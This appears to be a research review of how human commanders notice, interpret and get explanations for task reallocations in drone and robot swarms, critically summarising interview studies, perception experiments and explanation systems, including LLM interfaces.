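In an auction, agreement instead means that the drones have the same winning bids in their tables. When A, B and C finish the greedy auction after D's failure, they agree completely on an allocation worth 45, although one worth 47 is available. The commander could tell from the agreement figure that the bidding is over, but not that the result is good. A low figure could be more useful, because she would know that the allocation may be about to change. Drones that use response thresholds don't need to agree on anything, and for them the question about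 the threshold function would be more useful to her.

### Why explanations are hard to produce

Naiseh and colleagues also asked participants about their experience of getting explanations from swarms, and reported three difficulties. The first is that explanations take time to read. One participant warned that reading one in an emergency could delay and distract the operator.

The second is the number of agents. One participant said that the burden could be extreme for a swarm of 100, and another that irrelevant information grows exponentially with the number of agents. These opinions seem too pessimistic for some questions. To explain why two drones didn't swap tasks, a system needs those two drones' scores, whether the team has four members or a hundred. A full account of how the team reached its allocation is harder to give, since even eight agents can exchange nearly a thousand messages.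 Participants suggested tools that summarise the swarm's decision.

Finally, participants found it hard to make explanations sound, meaning true to the swarm's actual state. When bandwidth is limited, the information behind an explanation may be missing or out of date. As the CEDAR example showed, a single lost reply can make a worse allocation look better. One participant wanted the software to measure soundness before showing an explanation to the operator. Another suggested hiding explanations that did not match the swarm's actual state. This would avoid some errors, but the commander might take an empty display to mean that nothing had changed.

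### What experts ask about paths

*Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning* (Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues, 2022) is a similar study of software that plans collision-free routes for many robots. It covers routes, not the division of tasks, but the questions apply well to both. The team interviewed four experts for about an hour each. Two worked on warehouses, one on mining and construction, and one on computer games. Ten experts then filled in a questionnaire in which they explained three animated examples, criticised explanations the team had prepared, and added to a draft list of questions.

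The final list has five groups:

- **Plan:** Why did this robot take one path when I expected another? Why did it wait so long?
- **Metric:** Why isn't the plan's score higher?
- **Consistency:** Why does this robot always get precedence?
- **Algorithm:** Why does one method work better than another on this map?
- **Design:** Why do I need this many robots?

A commander could ask most of these about tasks instead of paths. The swarm survey has no separate category for the consistency questions, though they matter for prediction. A commander who knows why B keeps getting the urgent tasks is more likely to guess which agent will get the next one.

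Some experts asked what to change to get a certain behaviour, rather than asking "why". Brandao and colleagues reworded each of these as a question, "Why did I not get this behaviour?", and an explanation, "Because that would require this change." This makes the list tidier but hides that the experts wanted to change the plan. A commander who can override the agents may often want the same.

The experts also said that trouble often starts with one core event, such as a robot blocking a path, which then affects other robots. Some wanted explanations to identify that event, and several suggested describing the chain that followed. A system would need to give the whole chain to explain why C moved after D failed. Several participants criticised one of the prepared explanations for focusing on a single robot and leaving out the effects on the others.

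Most real planners produce routes that are good but not the best possible, so participants expected many explanations to come from how the algorithm works, such as the order in which it prioritises robots. Some experts said that even they didn't always have a good intuition for what a good solution looks like with hundreds of robots. A commander looking at a map is unlikely to do better. If she is told that the planner is sub-optimal, she would also need a comparison with a better plan, if the system can find one.

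One interviewee doubted that explanations should be the priority where people work next to robots, and thought it more urgent for robots to behave as people expect, so that nobody needs an explanation. By that standard, B and C might do better to stay where they are after D's failure. The team would give up two points, but the commander would not see a move that looks like a fault.

### What operators and commanders want to know

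The six drone operators whom Parnell and colleagues interviewed came from universities, industry and, in one case, the military. None had operated a swarm, so they could only imagine what they would need. One pictured half of the drones landing and said he would want to know whether those at the edge of the area had landed as a precaution while the others were far enough away to carry on. Another said that when something fails, he would want to know what it and everything else were going to do. He was asking for a prediction, whereas many of the swarm experts' questions were about causes. If the commander had heard in advance that B would cover for D and C would cover for B, C's move wouldn't have surprised her. The same operator also warned against giving people too much information.

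No interview study or survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked military or emergency commanders what they want a swarm to explain. Longo's *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) is a related report from a Dutch project on drone swarms for soldiers and first responders. It covers what operators can see and understand, and when they can refuse a system's suggestions, but it is a literature review and includes no interviews. In *Perspectives on the Use of UAVs Within Swedish Emergency Response* (2026), Grönbäck, Andersson Granberg and colleagues studied how emergency services use drones now and might use them in future. They found that effective use depends partly on the analytical skills of the pilot and the incident commander.

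Military personnel have taken part in research on explanations from a different kind of system, software that recommends targets. Two experiments with 2,015 Israeli participants, published as *Black Box Warfare* (2026) and summarised in *AI for Military Support* (2026), used a replica of such software. Participants tended to distrust its advice, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage. Adding explanations reduced this distrust and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluations. But participants were judging proposed strikes rather than task reallocations, and their reduced distrust doesn't show that they understood the system.

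*Avoiding automation surprise* (Grindley, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports the most useful recent interviews, with nine pilots of medium-sized or large drones, five of them serving in the Royal Air Force. Each described two real events involving individual aircraft, one in which they had stepped in during automated flight and one in which the system had called for an intervention. One pilot hadn't trusted the aircraft because "I don't know what it's doing". Another described automatic speed or height control that seemed to do the opposite of what the pilot had asked, and the urge to take over until its purpose became clear. A commander may feel the same urge when C leaves T3, so an explanation needs to reach her before she overrides the drones.

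Grindley and colleagues recommend that systems detect old data and alert the operator, which would suit a swarm better than hiding outdated explanations. They also recommend displays that help pilots spot changes instead of showing only the current status. For a swarm, a display could mark every drone that has just switched tasks. The swarm survey was unlikely to reveal this need, because its participants already knew that something had gone wrong.

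## Experiments: what people infer from watching the agents

When a display gives no reason for a change, the commander can infer one only from the movement on her map and perhaps a status line for each agent. Researchers have tested how well people can use such information to recognise what a swarm is doing, predict where it will go and notice when something changes. In most of these experiments, the agents move as a group and have no separate tasks, so the results apply to task reallocation only indirectly.

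### Recognising a behaviour

Walker (2017), in *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, showed 72 people videos of 2,048 simulated robots. The robots gathered at one point, moved in a common direction (flocking) or spread out, except for some that moved at random. At first, half of the robots moved at random. Each time a participant recognised a behaviour, the next video of it had more robots moving at random, and after a wrong answer it had fewer. In another six videos, every robot moved at random.

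On average, participants could still recognise a behaviour when 85% of the robots were moving at random and about 300 were performing it. Gathering was the easiest to recognise. Flocking takes a while to form, and participants who watched it for longer could recognise it with more of the robots moving at random. Several said they had unfocused their eyes and looked for a pattern in the whole picture.

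Participants identified purely random movement less often than any of the three behaviours, so they sometimes saw organisation where there was none. Three quarters of the videos did contain a behaviour, which may have encouraged such guesses. Similarly, if two drones that use response thresholds happen to switch tasks at the same moment, a commander may see a coordinated exchange, although each switch came from a separate random draw.

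### Showing every agent or only the group

In Walker's next experiment, 26 people watched 256 robots for 30 seconds at a time and drew on a touch screen the outline they expected the swarm to have at the end. Walker divided the area that the drawn and actual outlines shared by the total area they covered, so a perfect prediction scored 100%. Participants used four displays:

| Display | What the participant saw | Average accuracy |
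|---|---|---|
| Every robot | Position and heading of all 256 robots | 50.5% |
| Summary | The swarm's centre, an ellipse around all the robots and another around the middle half | 51.2% |
| Edge robots | Up to eight robots on the swarm's edge | 45.5% |
| Scattered robots | A sample of robots from throughout the swarm | 46.9% |

The summary worked as well as the full display, although it needs only 34 numbers per update instead of 768. Participants still clearly preferred to see every robot.

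Accuracy depended more on the behaviour than on the display. It was 66% when the robots spread out, 43% when they gathered and 40% when they flocked. Walker points out that part of this gap comes from the scoring, because a slightly careless line lowers the score less when the outline is large. Accuracy for flocking was only 25% for predictions made in the first 15 seconds, and a commander with seconds to decide would have to rely on such early predictions.

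People also misjudge where a group is. In *Human perception and prediction of robot swarm motion*, participants saw groups of triangles that stood for robots and predicted where the centre of each moving group would be. The same researchers had found earlier that a group's apparent heading biases people's judgement of its centre, even when the group is still. A display that marks the centre removes the need for that judgement.

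Walker then had 21 people steer a flock past obstacles to a goal. Three times per run, he stopped the simulation and asked them to draw the swarm's outline and heading, much as in Endsley's freeze test. Participants took longest to reach the goal when they saw only the edge robots. Their times were similar with the other three displays, but they located the swarm less accurately with the scattered robots than with the summary or the full display. Across all runs, the accuracy of their drawings explained only about 5% of the variation in how quickly they reached the goal. People could evidently steer well with a poor idea of where the swarm was, so a successful mission is weak evidence that the commander understood the swarm.

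A summary can also hide a reallocation completely. If B and C exchange tasks and each flies to where the other was, the centre and the ellipses end up where they started. The commander could not tell from the display which drones had switched, even though the same display was good enough for predicting the swarm's outline.

*The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues, 2023) reports that people in the team's earlier work preferred heatmaps for large swarms, urgent missions and tracking progress, but preferred to see individual drones when looking for faults. A commander who wonders why C left T3 is looking for a possible fault, so she needs to see C and its neighbours even if the swarm is too large to follow drone by drone.

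### Better pictures and more trust

The 2023 experiment tested the quality of the information that drones send back. Abioye and colleagues asked 120 people to supervise simulated drones searching a park for casualties. Participants chose the areas to search. They could assign drones to those areas themselves or let software do it, for example with the max-sum algorithm. The drones returned blurred images, and participants decided whether each showed a casualty. One group could also send a drone back for a sharper image.

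| | Blurred images only | Sharper images on request |
|---|---|---|
| Images classified | 720 | 656 |
| Correct classifications | 73% | 87% |
| Casualties missed | 83 | 49 |
| Average trust rating | 2.18 | 2.53 |
| Average workload rating | 4.14 | 4.84 |

Abioye and colleagues conclude that the two groups performed about equally well overall. However, their combined score gives speed twice the weight of accuracy, which is questionable when an error can mean leaving a casualty behind. Each participant did one scenario with eight images and one with twelve, and the number of images made no significant difference to their ratings of trust, workload or performance.

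The group with sharper images trusted the swarm more, but sharper images of the ground don't show how the drones divided the search. Participants were not asked why a drone was searching one area and not another. The group with sharper images may have understood the allocation no better than the other group.

### Noticing that a drone has gone

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested whether people notice a change at all. Participants watched seven-second clips of drones in four colours flocking across a map. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants then named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. For 16 people, the number of drones ranged from 4 to 20 and either stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. For another 18, it ranged from 8 to 24 and either stayed the same or changed by between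 4 and 16.

Small changes in swarm size from one clip to the next had little effect on accuracy. Compared with swarms of the same size that had not changed since the previous clip, accuracy was lower for swarms that had grown by eight drones and higher for swarms that had shrunk by eight.

Workload followed a different pattern. After a small decrease in swarm size, participants rated their workload as high as or higher than when the size hadn't changed, as if some of the earlier effort remained. After a small increase, they rated it the same or lower. These differences shrank as the changes in size got larger. In the survey afterwards, though, participants seldom described small increases as easier, and some said that growing swarms stressed them.

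Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change causes a mental reset. In their preprint, they had hypothesised that larger changes would move workload further from its usual level. The results went the other way, and the published version gives the reset as the hypothesis. The reset may be the right explanation, but it needs a test on new data. The samples were also small, and the conclusions rest on averages and standard errors, without significance tests.

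These participants knew that a drone would vanish and could get a quarter of the answers right by guessing. A commander would probably miss more changes than the participants did, because she doesn't know when to look and a drone that switches tasks stays on the map and only changes direction. Hunt and colleagues note that software could often report a failed drone automatically. It could often report a task switch too, because each drone has a record of its current task.

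### Waiting for the swarm to settle

A commander who notices a change may step in before it is complete. Suppose D has failed and B has left T2 for T4, but C hasn't yet heard that T2 is free. The team scores 43, and the commander sees an abandoned task that B had been handling well. If she orders B back, the score rises to 45, so her order appears to have worked. Waiting for C to take T2 would have raised the score to 47.

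Leaving a swarm alone for a while can give a better result than acting at once, an effect researchers call neglect benevolence. Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, defined it formally, proved that it occurs in a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm for finding the best time to act. They argue that people have a limited ability to estimate this time and that software could help them.

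The main experiment used robots that have to agree on a direction. When the operator orders a heading, each robot misreads it slightly because its own sense of direction is off. Every two seconds, each robot then replaces its heading with the average of its own and its neighbours' headings. In a simplified case, four robots stand in a row, each can sense only the robots next to it, and the order is to head due east, or 90°:

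| Rounds of averaging | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Robot 4 | Widest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54° | 78° | 102° | 126° | 72° |
| 1 | 66° | 78° | 102° | 114° | 48° |
| 2 | 72° | 82° | 98° | 108° | 36° |
| 3 | 77° | 84° | 96° | 103° | 26° |

After one round, the robots still look scattered, so an impatient operator might repeat the order. Each robot would then misread it again, and the gap would return to 72°. Repeating the order every two seconds would keep the robots from ever agreeing, and they would drift apart until they lost sight of each other.

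In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012), Walker, Nunnally and colleagues had 21 people guide 40 such robots in a search for targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so keeping the swarm together helped. In two of the three conditions, messages took ten seconds in each direction, so operators saw the result of an order only after 20 seconds. In one of these two, the display predicted where each robot would be by then.

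| | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of orders | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Average connectivity | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Average number of targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

Connectivity measures how well the robots are linked to each other and is zero when the swarm has split. With a delay, operators gave fewer orders and the swarm stayed better connected, which Walker and colleagues take as considerable support for neglect benevolence. But operators who had a delay and no prediction also found significantly fewer targets, so the experiment doesn't show that waiting longer improved the mission. Having some operators wait when there is no delay would be a clearer test.

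In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015), participants learned to change a swarm's shape at close to the best time. Displays that showed the swarm's progress towards agreement could improve their performance. For task reallocation, a similar display could show how many drones agree on the winning bids.

A sense of timing learned from one swarm may not apply to another. Imran, Abdalwhab and colleagues (2026), in *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics*, ran the same program on small tabletop robots, drones and human-sized ground robots. In one behaviour, the robots repeatedly moved apart and came back together. Each cycle took about 158 control steps on both the drones and the ground robots, but lasted 26.9 seconds on the drones and 7.6 on the ground robots, because the drones ran their control program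 more slowly. A commander who had trained with the ground robots might think the drones were stuck when they were only a third of the way through a cycle.

Waiting also helps only if the swarm does settle, and agents that keep receiving new tasks may never do so.

### Several causes for the same move

Even a commander who notices a switch and waits for it to finish may not be able to tell why it happened. Suppose that all four drones are working, with B on T2 and C on T3, and she sees C turn towards T2. At least three events could produce that turn:

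| Cause | What B does | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| B has failed, so C takes over T2 | Stops working | Let C continue and look for B |
| C's route to T2 has become shorter, so C now bids 19 against B's 17 | Moves to T3 | Let both continue |
| B's messages no longer reach C, so C deletes B's bids as if B had failed | Stays on T2 | Send C back to T3 |

In the second case, B stays on T2 until C's higher bid reaches it. Until then, the map looks the same as when C has lost contact with B. If B has failed, its symbol may also stay at T2 for a while, because that is the last position it reported. The commander may therefore see the same picture in all three cases when she has to decide.

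If she can see both drones and has time to wait, B's next move will help her narrow down the cause. An up-to-date status line reading "B active" would rule out the failure. C's own log might not help. Whether B failed or the link broke, C would receive no messages from B, and the log would record that C took over from a drone that had stopped responding. If the drones use response thresholds, C may also have switched tasks because of a random draw.

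This ambiguity follows from how the algorithms work. None of the experiments above tested whether people could resolve it, because they mostly measured recognition, prediction, workload and task success. Imran and colleagues did use questionnaires to ask 54 audience members at three public performances how they interpreted the swarms' movements. The audience found it easier to see meaning in the movements of the tabletop robots than in those of the drones or ground robots. They compared the tabletop robots to ants and cells, and often described them as helping each other or working towards a shared goal. Some people saw the ground robots as graceful dancers, and others saw them as aggressive machines.

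All three swarms ran the same behavioural code but differed in size, sound, costume and staging, so the study can't show which of these shaped the audience's impressions. Its questions were about meaning and feelings, and it didn't test whether anyone could work out the robots' rules. People may see purpose in a swarm's movement and still be wrong about what caused it.

*Human-in-the-loop Planning and Monitoring of Swarm Search and Service Missions* (Chandarana, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) reports the closest test of whether people can find a cause by watching. Twenty-four participants each watched five simulated missions in which vehicles searched an area and broke away from the swarm to deal with jobs they found. The participants had to decide whether a mission was running normally, had more jobs than expected, had too few vehicles or had more than it needed. These causes are hard to separate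 because a larger swarm searches faster and finds more jobs. Up to a point, adding vehicles can therefore increase the number of jobs the swarm misses.

Participants who had a computed forecast of how each mission should go judged an average of 3.5 of the five missions correctly, compared with 2 for those without it. Those without the forecast tended to blame a shortage of vehicles whenever the swarm missed jobs. The swarm missed jobs in four missions, but a shortage was the cause in only one. Two of the others were running normally, and the third had more jobs than expected. The group without the forecast also decided faster, taking about two minutes on average instead of three and a half.

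## Experiments: explaining an allocation when asked

A commander who can't tell from the map why C isn't on T3 could ask. Several research groups have built systems that answer questions like "Why is this robot not on that task?" and have tested them on people. In these systems, one program holds all the team's data and computes the whole plan, whereas the agents designed by Rachmut and colleagues ask each other for the figures needed to answer.

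### Replaying a negotiation

Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020), in *Why didn't you allocate this task to them?*, built an allocator for teams of people. It knows what each task costs each member, for example in hours of work, and what each allocation costs the team as a whole. To find an allocation that everyone would accept, it simulates a negotiation:

1. The allocator and the members take turns to propose an allocation. Each proposes whichever remaining allocation costs it least.
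2. The others accept the proposal or refuse it. A member refuses if she expects to do better by holding out, although every further round adds to the cost.
3. The program works backwards from the last possible round to find the proposal that nobody would refuse, and announces it.

Real team members know their own costs but can only guess their colleagues'. One of them may therefore think that another allocation would suit her better and that the others would agree to it. If she proposes it, the program restarts the negotiation from her proposal, using the true costs and leaving out its own allocation. It replies with a diagram of the refusals and new proposals that would follow. Zahedi and colleagues prove that this negotiation always ends in an allocation that costs her at least as much as the original. In their example, two people share five projects, and the one who has two of them wants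 to hand one over. The program shows in three steps that she would gain nothing.

Thirty-eight students judged two such allocations. In one, they were a sous-chef sharing three tasks with a chef, and in the other a senior student sharing five parts of a class project with a junior one. Most thought the allocations were fair. Those who preferred an alternative rated three replies from 1 to 5:

| Reply | Understandable (cooking / project) | Convincing (cooking / project) |
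|---|---|---|
| The others would refuse, and the result might be worse | 4.5 / 4.4 | 2.33 / 2.8 |
| Every cost of every allocation | 4.3 / 4.2 | 4 / 3.4 |
| The simulated negotiation | 4.5 / 3.8 | 4 / 4.4 |

No reply was rated more understandable than the first, which contains almost no information. People evidently rated how easy the reply was to read. It doesn't explain why the others would refuse, so a high rating doesn't show that a person knows the cause of an allocation. Another 40 students, who saw only the negotiation, found it understandable and moderately convincing on average.

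For drones that hold an auction, a replay of this kind would give the real cause, such as B outbidding C for T2. However, it can also lead a commander to reject a good idea. After D's failure, the greedy auction left the drones with 45 points. If the commander suggests B on T4 and C on T2, the replay would show B outbidding C for T2 again and the drones returning to 45 points. She would learn why they wouldn't adopt her suggestion, but she might conclude that it was worse, when it scores 47. The proof by Zahedi and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it covers a member who wants to lower her own cost, not a commander who wants the best total for the team.

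### Solving the problem again

Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, turn the question into a demand. Their method, CMAoE, has four steps:

1. The user names something that the plan lacks, such as having C on T3.
2. The program adds a rule that forces the new plan to include it.
3. It solves the problem again, maximising α × quality − β × changes, where "changes" counts the differences from the original plan.
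4. It reports how much quality the new plan loses. A longer version also lists what each agent would give up and get.

Suppose D has failed, the drones have reached the 47-point allocation, and the commander asks why C isn't on T3. If α is much larger than β, quality comes first and B goes back to T2:

| Drone | Gives up | Gets |
|---|---|---|
| B | T4 (15) | T2 (17) |
| C | T2 (14) | T3 (10) |

The total falls from 47 to 45. If β is much larger than α, the program changes as little as possible, so B stays on T4 and the total falls to 43. Zehtabi and colleagues conclude that the two settings mostly give similar results, but their own figures for task allocation show the two within 30% of each other on both quality and length of explanation in only 30 of 100 questions.

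Putting quality first can also reveal a better allocation than the original. In the greedy case, a commander who asked why B wasn't on T4 was told that the total would fall from 45 to 43, because the comparison left C on T3. CMAoE would put B on T4, move C to T2, and report a rise to 47, so she would discover the better allocation by asking about a single drone. If CMAoE prioritised the fewest changes instead, it would give her the misleading 43 again. The method isn't meant for finding such mistakes, because it assumes that the original plan is optimal.

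For task allocation, solving the problem again took longer than finding the original plan, but usually less than ten times as long.

Zehtabi and colleagues tested the explanations on 207 computer science students in four settings: packing a shared depot, dividing tasks, seating wedding guests and routing vehicles. They deliberately gave participants plans that treated them badly. Participants rated their satisfaction and their desire to complain from 1 to 5, read one of three replies, and rated both again. These are the averages for dividing tasks:

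| | Satisfaction | Desire to complain |
|---|---|---|
| Before any reply | 1.79 | 3.82 |
| After "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated" | 1.63 | 4.00 |
| After the loss of quality | 2.70 | 2.67 |
| After the full list of changes | 2.59 | 2.89 |

The apology was a control, to check that people weren't just responding to getting any reply. A second study with 40 people compared CMAoE with explanations of how the user's own inputs would have had to differ for her to get her wish. In the depot problem, CMAoE reduced people's desire to complain more than those explanations did, but in the seating problem it made no significant difference to that desire.

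The only comprehension question was about the setting, such as the algorithm's goal, so it didn't test whether participants had learned anything from the explanation. Reducing the desire to complain is also a doubtful aim for commanders, who should object to a bad plan. CMAoE assumes the plan is optimal, so the studies had no condition in which participants should have kept objecting.

### Finding errors in the problem description

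A planner can also find the best plan for the wrong problem. If someone has entered an ambulance's speed incorrectly, the planner will give it too much work or too little. Schneider, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *CE-MRS*, designed their explanations to help people find such errors. CE-MRS works as follows:

1. The user asks one or more questions of the form "Why is this robot not assigned to that task?" Together, they define an alternative allocation.
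2. The planner computes a new schedule for this allocation and then new routes.
3. If the alternative is impossible, the system gives the reason. A robot may lack a capability, a task may come before one it depends on, or there may be no route.
4. Otherwise, the system compares the total time, the time for each task and the time for each robot. It drops the small differences, using a threshold of 0.1 that the team chose by simulation.
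5. It puts the remaining differences into sentence templates, together with the capabilities of the robots involved and the requirements of the task.

In one example, the user asks for a dump truck instead of an ambulance to clear some debris. The system replies that the mission would take 63.4 minutes instead of 45.55, and gives the speeds of the two vehicles as 4 and 40 metres per second. The ambulance's true speed is 8, so the user has found an error. (The system also calls the longer mission "32% more time", although the increase is 39%. It seems to divide by the average of the two times.)

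Schneider and colleagues recruited 22 people at a US university and gave half of them CE-MRS and half CMAoE. After a tutorial, a short test and two practice rounds, everyone worked through six emergency scenarios in random order. Each scenario had four robots (a dump truck, two fire trucks and an ambulance) and seven tasks, including clearing debris, rescuing people and defusing a bomb. A pilot had shown that even a problem of this size took considerable effort.

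Two of the six problem descriptions were correct. The other four each contained five planted errors. Of these twenty errors, ten were in what the tasks required, eight in what the robots could do, and two in the robots' speeds. Participants first said whether the plan looked right. If they thought it did, they could move on. Otherwise, they could ask about alternatives and correct the description one value at a time. They finished by declaring the description correct or by saying that it still had errors they couldn't fix.

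| | CE-MRS | CMAoE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements before explanations | 77.3% | 69.7% |
| Planted errors corrected | 62.7% | 29.5% |
| Unnecessary corrections, on average | 1.33 | 5.24 |
| Scenarios that ended with an error left | 75% | 100% |
| Correct judgements after explanations | 18.2% | 22.7% |

The first row is less impressive than it looks, because four of the six descriptions were wrong and someone who called all six wrong would have scored 67%.

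CE-MRS clearly helped people correct errors in the robots' capabilities and the tasks' requirements. The two groups did about equally well at correcting errors in speeds. This fits what participants saw. When a wrong capability made an alternative impossible, CMAoE reported only that the alternative couldn't run, whereas CE-MRS printed the capabilities and requirements, including the wrong one. When a speed was wrong, CMAoE could still show that a robot took surprisingly long. The benefit may therefore have come mainly from showing people the relevant data. A third group given a plain table of the data and no explanations would have tested this.

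The sample was small, with 11 people in each group, and the average age was 24.7. The paper reports 17 men, 9 women and one person who didn't disclose their gender. That makes 27 people, who can't be divided into groups of 11, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

### Why repair did not improve judgement

A participant can correct an error once she finds one wrong value, but to judge that a description is right, she has to be sure of every value. Each CE-MRS answer covers the robots and tasks involved in one alternative, and there are 28 robot-task pairs, so finding five correct values leaves the rest unchecked. A participant who has just corrected four errors may feel that she has finished when one error is left.

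The comparison can also mislead her, because the planner computes both plans from the same faulty description. With the ambulance's speed set at 40 metres per second, the planner calculates that the original plan is about 18 minutes faster. If she looks only at the totals, she has good reason to approve that plan. She has to notice the impossible speed to realise that the time saving is false.

The fall from 77.3% to 18.2% doesn't show that explanations harmed people's judgement, because the two questions came at different moments. Anyone who still suspected an error could keep looking, so those who stopped mostly thought they had found everything. A description with one error left is also harder to judge than one with five.

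Even so, the result matters for anyone who has to approve a plan. In the CMAoE group, every faulty scenario still had errors at the end, but participants seldom said so. In the CE-MRS group, a quarter of the scenarios ended without errors, but participants judged only 18.2% correctly. If both figures cover the same 44 faulty scenarios, some participants corrected every error in a description and still believed that errors remained.

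Schneider and colleagues note that neither method was designed to assess whether a plan is optimal, and they call for other techniques to do that. A simple start would be to list the values the user has not yet checked.

Explanations on request also depend on the user suspecting that something is wrong. A participant who thought a faulty plan looked right could move on without seeing an explanation. Similarly, a commander who doesn't notice a reallocation won't ask about it.

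### From a reviewed plan to a moving swarm

The participants in these studies examined finished plans. CE-MRS participants had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole session, and their robots waited while they asked questions. A commander may have only a few seconds, and researchers have tested explanations under such time pressure separately.

The central program is another obstacle, because drones with poor radio links can't reliably send it their current scores. Working from old scores, it might explain an allocation the drones had already abandoned, or recommend one that their own algorithm would undo in the next round of bids.

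These systems also compare two plans for the same situation, but a reallocation happens because the situation has changed. CMAoE's answer about C and T3, that the total would fall from 47 to 45, doesn't mention D's failure. The commander would know that C's move was right but not what caused it.

To include the cause, a system would have to solve the problem with and without D and show her both results. A program that saved each earlier problem could do this, but she would still need the bid log to know what the drones themselves had compared.

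### Asking in ordinary language

CE-MRS and CMAoE accept only questions in a fixed form. Since 2025, many researchers have put a large language model (LLM), the type of program behind chatbots, between people and robots so that users can write or speak freely. Some of these interfaces only pass on commands. In *SwarmChat*, Eumi, Abbass and Marcus (2025) describe one that turns keywords such as "move" and "patrol" into possible orders for a robot. They report high user satisfaction, but the program calculates the satisfaction level with a formula, and they leave large user studies to future work.

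An LLM can make up an answer, and one way to prevent this is to leave the calculation to a planner. The assistant in *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026) does this for a single rover. If a scientist asks why the rover doesn't visit the sites in another order, the LLM has the planner compute a plan with that order and explains the result. The LLM cannot override the planner, and it doesn't tell the scientist what to do. This approach is similar to CMAoE with a conversational interface.

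The LLM can still misread the question or misreport the planner's result. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) checked for misreading in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*. They asked 131 people to plan a family's afternoon, choosing among 19 goals that couldn't all fit. About half used fixed questions and answers, and the others could write to an LLM. A separate program computed which goals conflicted.

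In a sample of 100 questions, the LLM correctly identified the type of question and its subject in 91. In most of the failures, it either asked for clarification unnecessarily or replied without consulting the program that computed the conflicts. The second kind of failure is more dangerous because the reply may sound like a computed one. Fouilhé and colleagues used a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, and a stronger one might make fewer mistakes. They did not measure whether the LLM's summaries of the results were correct.

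Participants rated the LLM version as more helpful, but their plans were not significantly better, averaging 20.8 points out of 27 against 20.5. Participants chose about 62% of their questions from the LLM's suggestions. A commander under pressure might do the same, and what she learned would then depend largely on those suggestions.

*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) cites a single-robot study in which people found an LLM's explanations less understandable and less trustworthy than ones built from templates. The paper also points out that nothing guarantees that an LLM's explanation matches the reasoning of the program it describes.

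*What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) stresses that the answers depend on what the robot has logged. For example, suppose C had only lost contact with B, but an LLM turned C's log entry into "B has failed". The commander would get a fluent but false reason, and she might send someone to look for a drone that was working normally.

The chat window in *LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2025) comes closer to explaining a change. It lists the user's commands, events detected by the robots and new task allocations in chronological order, each in its own colour. The paper calls this transparent because the event and the new plan appear together. That works well when one event leads to one new plan, but if two events arrive just before a reallocation, a commander can't tell from the order which one caused it. The metrics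 for the paper's text dataset score the plans themselves, including whether the robots can carry them out and whether an expert thinks they will succeed.

The largest of these systems handles reallocations during a mission. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), one operator supervised 40 simulated robots for 11 minutes. An LLM proposed the steps for each task, and a separate scheduler assigned them to robots. In one case, a ground vehicle was on its way to fetch water when a drone found a closer source. The scheduler redirected the vehicle, which cut the job's time from 40 seconds to 23. An operator could easily grasp why the vehicle was redirected if the display showed her the new source.

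Chen and colleagues tested the system with 18 volunteers, 15 of whom had no relevant expertise. Compared with manual planning, it raised plan quality from 7.9 to 9.0 and cut the non-experts' planning time from 101 seconds to 48. Volunteers also had a lower heart rate and reported less workload. Removing human verification lowered plan quality from 9.8 to 5.9, which suggests that people caught many of the LLM's mistakes. But they checked proposed steps before the robots carried them out, and the reported results don't include questions about why a robot had changed its task.

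Chen and colleagues also report that their plans were nearly 98% predictable, and infer that operators could anticipate them more easily. This figure comes from their comparison of planning methods, not from the volunteers' answers.

No published study of an interface of this kind from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether users knew why robots had swapped tasks, or how often the interface's explanations were true. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) reports 255 simulated drone missions and lists as future work a user study that will measure workload, planning time and how well people detect errors.

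## Experiments: explanations and forecasts during a mission

Some displays show an explanation as soon as a drone changes its behaviour, without the commander having to ask. She has to read it while the mission continues, and another drone may change course before she finishes. What the display should show depends on how much she can take in and what she has to decide.

### Brief and detailed explanations

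Agrawal and Cleland-Huang began with a detailed display. When a drone reacted to an event, a box opened showing the drone's response, the reason for it, and the changes in speed and altitude. They showed recordings of this display to 26 students, and 83% couldn't understand or check all the events that happened at the same time.

In the redesigned display, a short label beside the drone's symbol described the event and the drone's response, for example that the drone had detected mist and was flying lower and slower. The box now included frames from the drone's camera, but it opened only when the drone's confidence in its decision fell below a threshold.

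The main study used five mission videos, each about 90 seconds long. Seventy-eight online crowd workers watched one video each, and seven people with drone experience, including pilots, developers and researchers, watched all five. The team froze each video after an explanation had appeared. Participants then described what was happening. The crowd workers also answered multiple-choice questions about the conditions, the drones' speed and altitude, and whether the drones had acted appropriately.

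| Video | What the drones reported | Was it true? | Crowd workers' correct answers | Median workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person | No | 23% | 66 |
| 2 | Mist | Yes | 62.5% | 72.5 |
| 3 | A person and mist, in brief | Only the person | 39.5% | 86 |
| 4 | A person and mist, in detail | Only the person | 32% | 84.5 |
| 5 | A mechanical failure and a new route | Yes | 49% | 74 |

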